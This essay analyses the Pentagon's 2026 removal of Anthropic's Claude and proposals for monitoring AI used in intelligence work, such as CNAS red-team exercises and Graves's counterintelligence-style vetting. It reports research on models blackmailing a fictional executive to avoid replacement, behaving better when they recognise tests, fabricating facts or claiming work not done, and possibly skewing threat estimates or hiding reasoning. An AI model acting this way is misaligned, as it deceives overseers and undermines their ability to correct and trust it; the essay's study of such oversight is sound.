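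The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, made the best argument for that side. It argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. That seems right about refusals, since a commander who can't get an answer is in trouble whatever the reason. But the commander at least knows the answer is missing and can ask someone else. A threat estimate that someone had skewed would look like any other estimate. The courts' accounts of the dispute contain no example of Claude misjudging an enemy.

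Some of the doubt was about the model itself. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That objection would apply equally to the model that replaced Claude. A model isn't more honest because its supplier accepts all the Pentagon's terms, so replacing Claude could settle the dispute over who controls its use without helping the Pentagon judge what its AI reports about an enemy.

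Anthropic couldn't make that judgment for the Pentagon either, because it doesn't see what military users ask Claude or what Claude answers. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into service, partly by comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They are a real check on the supplier, but a model that recognises a test can behave better in it than in use.

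### Dropping Claude in the middle of a war

Trump's order took effect immediately for most agencies. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Trump gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on Claude up to six months, and on 5 March the Pentagon told its components to remove it within 180 days. The Pentagon therefore planned to keep Claude through months of possible fighting, although it had warned of sabotage in the middle of a battle.

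The California court cited the government's continued dealings with Anthropic as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. The transition period alone would be weak evidence, because a military that depended on a system might have to keep using it for a while even if it distrusted the maker. Michael's email and the government's talks with Anthropic from April about using its newer model, Mythos, are stronger evidence, because winding down an old contract does not require a new one.

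A faction that distrusted the AI itself would face the same difficulty. In a made-up example, the faction needs six months to install a replacement. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned, and a 5 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would do serious harm in any month. Each month without an AI carries a risk of serious defeat of 1 per cent in peacetime and 4 per cent in war.

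| | Calculation | Risk over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI until the replacement is ready | 0.30 × (1 − 0.95⁶) | 8% |
| Switch it off now, in peacetime | 1 − 0.99⁶ | 6% |
| Switch it off now, in war | 1 − 0.96⁶ | 22% |

If the two harms are equally bad, the faction should switch the AI off at once in peacetime and keep it in war, even though it suspects the AI equally in both. If the replacement could be ready in a month, keeping the suspect AI until then would carry a risk of only 1.5 per cent. A faction therefore gains a good deal by preparing a replacement before it has a reason to use one. It also has to ask where the 4 per cent threat estimate came from, because if the suspect AI supplied it, the faction would be keeping the AI on the AI's own advice.

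The CIA seems to have learned that it needs replacements available for the models it uses. Ellis said in his April speech that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it and that it wanted several suppliers. Having several would protect the agency well if one company withdrew its model, but less well against a mistaken view of an enemy, because models from different companies often make the same errors.

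War also made it harder for outsiders to review the Pentagon's decision. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judges have good reasons for that caution, which in this case helped the Pentagon remove a supplier it distrusted. But the same reasoning could protect a decision to keep an AI that outsiders thought dangerous.

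Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activity, about a month after the original 180 days ran out. The delay may be partly due to the California court, which had blocked part of the government's action since March. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the new deadline. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needed to exclude Anthropic broadly from its contracts.

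### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth had set out the Pentagon's wider policy on AI in January, during the negotiations with Anthropic. His AI strategy aimed for an "AI-first" fighting force, required every contract for AI services to allow any lawful use, and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, but the Pentagon's AI office defines it elsewhere as how well a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values. Hegseth may therefore have meant that the military should tolerate ordinary flaws, rather than a model that works against its users.

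In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe argued for adopting new technology faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said the CIA used to take up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time the technology was out of date. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He said no approach is free of risk, so the CIA will take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct", while people continue to make the decisions.

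Much of this is persuasive. A long delay leaves analysts with worse tools, people can die when a warning comes late, and the officers who believed Curveball made their mistake without AI. Ratcliffe could also point to successes, including the capture of Maduro and the rescue of an American airman in Iran, but he credited intelligence work and technology in general, not language models. Correcting course works best when mistakes are obvious. If a search for a lost airman fails, everyone knows within days, but an agency may never learn that it misjudged an enemy's intentions.

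*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, is the most detailed reply to the January strategy. CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency "appropriate" but thinks alignment will soon limit what the military can do with AI. Until recently, models weren't capable enough for anyone to give them much authority. As they improve, agencies will want to give them access to more data and connect them to command systems, and will need to know whether the models can be trusted with that access.

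CNAS argues that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability because greater capability can make it worse. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right-hand end. A faster AI would have reached the wrong place sooner. Similarly, if developers reward a model for analysis that looks rigorous, it may learn only to make its analysis look rigorous, and a more capable model would do so more convincingly.

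The paper's evidence that current models might act against their users is mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, leading models that faced replacement often blackmailed a fictional executive to prevent it. CNAS concedes that critics reasonably called the set-up unrealistic. Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, in some misalignment tests, Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. It also misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion. The lower blackmail rate may therefore be partly due to the model's greater ability to recognise tests.

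Conversations that resembled real use provide better evidence. In these, OpenAI found that GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it hadn't, even though its written reasoning indicated that these statements were false. Such dishonesty in ordinary work is very different from skewing a threat estimate to gain freedom. CNAS expects misalignment to be more likely in military use, because war produces situations that training didn't cover and secret work requires a model to withhold information and deceive on command. It acknowledges that researchers have hardly tested this.

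These findings are a stronger reason for the Pentagon to test a model before widening its access than to slow all its work with AI. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators and tries to get past the controls. It also recommends buying from at least two independent developers. Models sometimes reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, and CNAS warns the government against penalising developers when this happens. Developers might respond by training their models to hide the reasoning, and the government would then lose one of its better warnings.

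### Does AI-assisted analysis feed the urgency?

The case for speed depends on how far rivals have progressed. CNAS reports that China's military is trying to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems, and cites three studies that outside researchers published in 2024 and 2025. The studies are good evidence of Chinese interest but weaker evidence that a few months' delay would be dangerous for America, and one of them is about the technological obstacles that Chinese experts see. Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons" but did not estimate China's progress.

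The government's best evidence is presumably secret. Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, which includes how China and other adversaries are using AI. He did not say whether AI had helped produce those reports, though an agency with 300 AI projects might well use it for them. If it did, the reports on China's progress in AI could be used to argue for giving AI more of the CIA's work, including more of the reporting on China.

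Nothing public shows that language models have skewed the CIA's assessments of Chinese AI, and outside studies would justify some urgency about China's progress even if they had. The CIA could check with fairly little effort by marking each report on Chinese AI to show whether a model had helped select, translate or draft it, and by asking a few analysts to estimate China's progress from the original material without using AI. If the assisted reports were consistently more alarming than the work done without AI, the agency would have to find out which was right.

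### Treating an AI like an officer with a clearance

Ellis's speech prompted a proposal from Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that agencies should watch an AI much as they watch people with access to secrets. She would apply this only to systems that have trusted access and some discretion, can shape what an agency believes, and have inner workings that are hard to inspect.

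Graves's closest historical comparison is Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence. Philby stole secrets, but he also helped decide what Britain thought about the Soviet Union. She uses the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to make a similar point about honest mistakes. Israel had many reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but its analysts discounted them because they assumed Egypt wouldn't attack without air superiority. An AI that chooses which reports an analyst reads could impose a similar assumption without any spy or hidden aim.

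Under Graves's proposal, a counterintelligence officer inside the agency would record which data each AI had used and which reports it had influenced. The officer would also check whether each AI behaved differently in important work than in routine work, and compare its answers with readings of its internal activity. The agency would vet each model repeatedly instead of approving it once, because the model's tasks and researchers' knowledge of its faults change even if the model doesn't. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would reopen the judgments it had shaped, since, as Graves points out, a company that repairs its model can't recall an intelligence estimate.

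Reopening judgments would take a great deal of work, and Graves doesn't estimate the staff or money needed. After Aldrich Ames's arrest, a CIA team took a year and a half to assess the damage, a job that included reviewing about 900 suspect reports, or roughly 50 a month. If a model had helped with 20 reports a day for six months, a team working at that pace would need about six years to review all 3,600 or so. The comparison is rough because the Ames team also had other things to assess. Using another AI to speed up the review would help only if that AI didn't share the first one's faults.

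An agency could begin by checking a random sample of reports. If reviewers found that 30 of 300 were distorted, the true share would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent. They still wouldn't know which of the remaining reports were wrong, so they would have to start with those used for decisions that leaders could still change. Even a quick review might come too late if an estimate had already led to an attack.

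The reviewers would also be hard to find, because they would need a security clearance, experience in counterintelligence, and enough technical knowledge to understand tests of a model. CNAS notes that most people with the technical skills work in the private sector, and suggests clearing some of them in advance so that the government can call on them in a crisis. Many would presumably come from the companies whose models they would judge.

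A complete record of what every AI had read would reveal much of what the agency knew, so foreign intelligence services would badly want it. Giving the whole record to a few trusted counterintelligence officers isn't obviously safe, because Philby worked in counterintelligence, as did Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow for more than two decades. An agency could instead show those officers only which reports a model had contributed to, and have people already cleared to read each report re-examine it.

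Repeated vetting would also conflict with the CIA's push for speed. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, but the CIA now wants to finish most purchases in six months, and a model may be out of date soon after it passes. The agency could vet a model quickly for limited work and more thoroughly before allowing it to draft key judgments. It would need to decide in advance what result would clear a suspect model. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations, and the hunt for Soviet agents under Angleton shows the danger of investigators no longer believing such explanations.

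Keeping records is the most urgent part of her proposal and probably the cheapest. The agency would have to mark each report at the time of writing and keep the records in a system that the AI could not alter. Analysts edit drafts, quote one another and reuse old paragraphs, so after a year nobody may remember which sentences originally came from a model. The CIA can hire more reviewers later if it needs them, but it can't reopen the judgments a model shaped unless someone recorded which ones they were.
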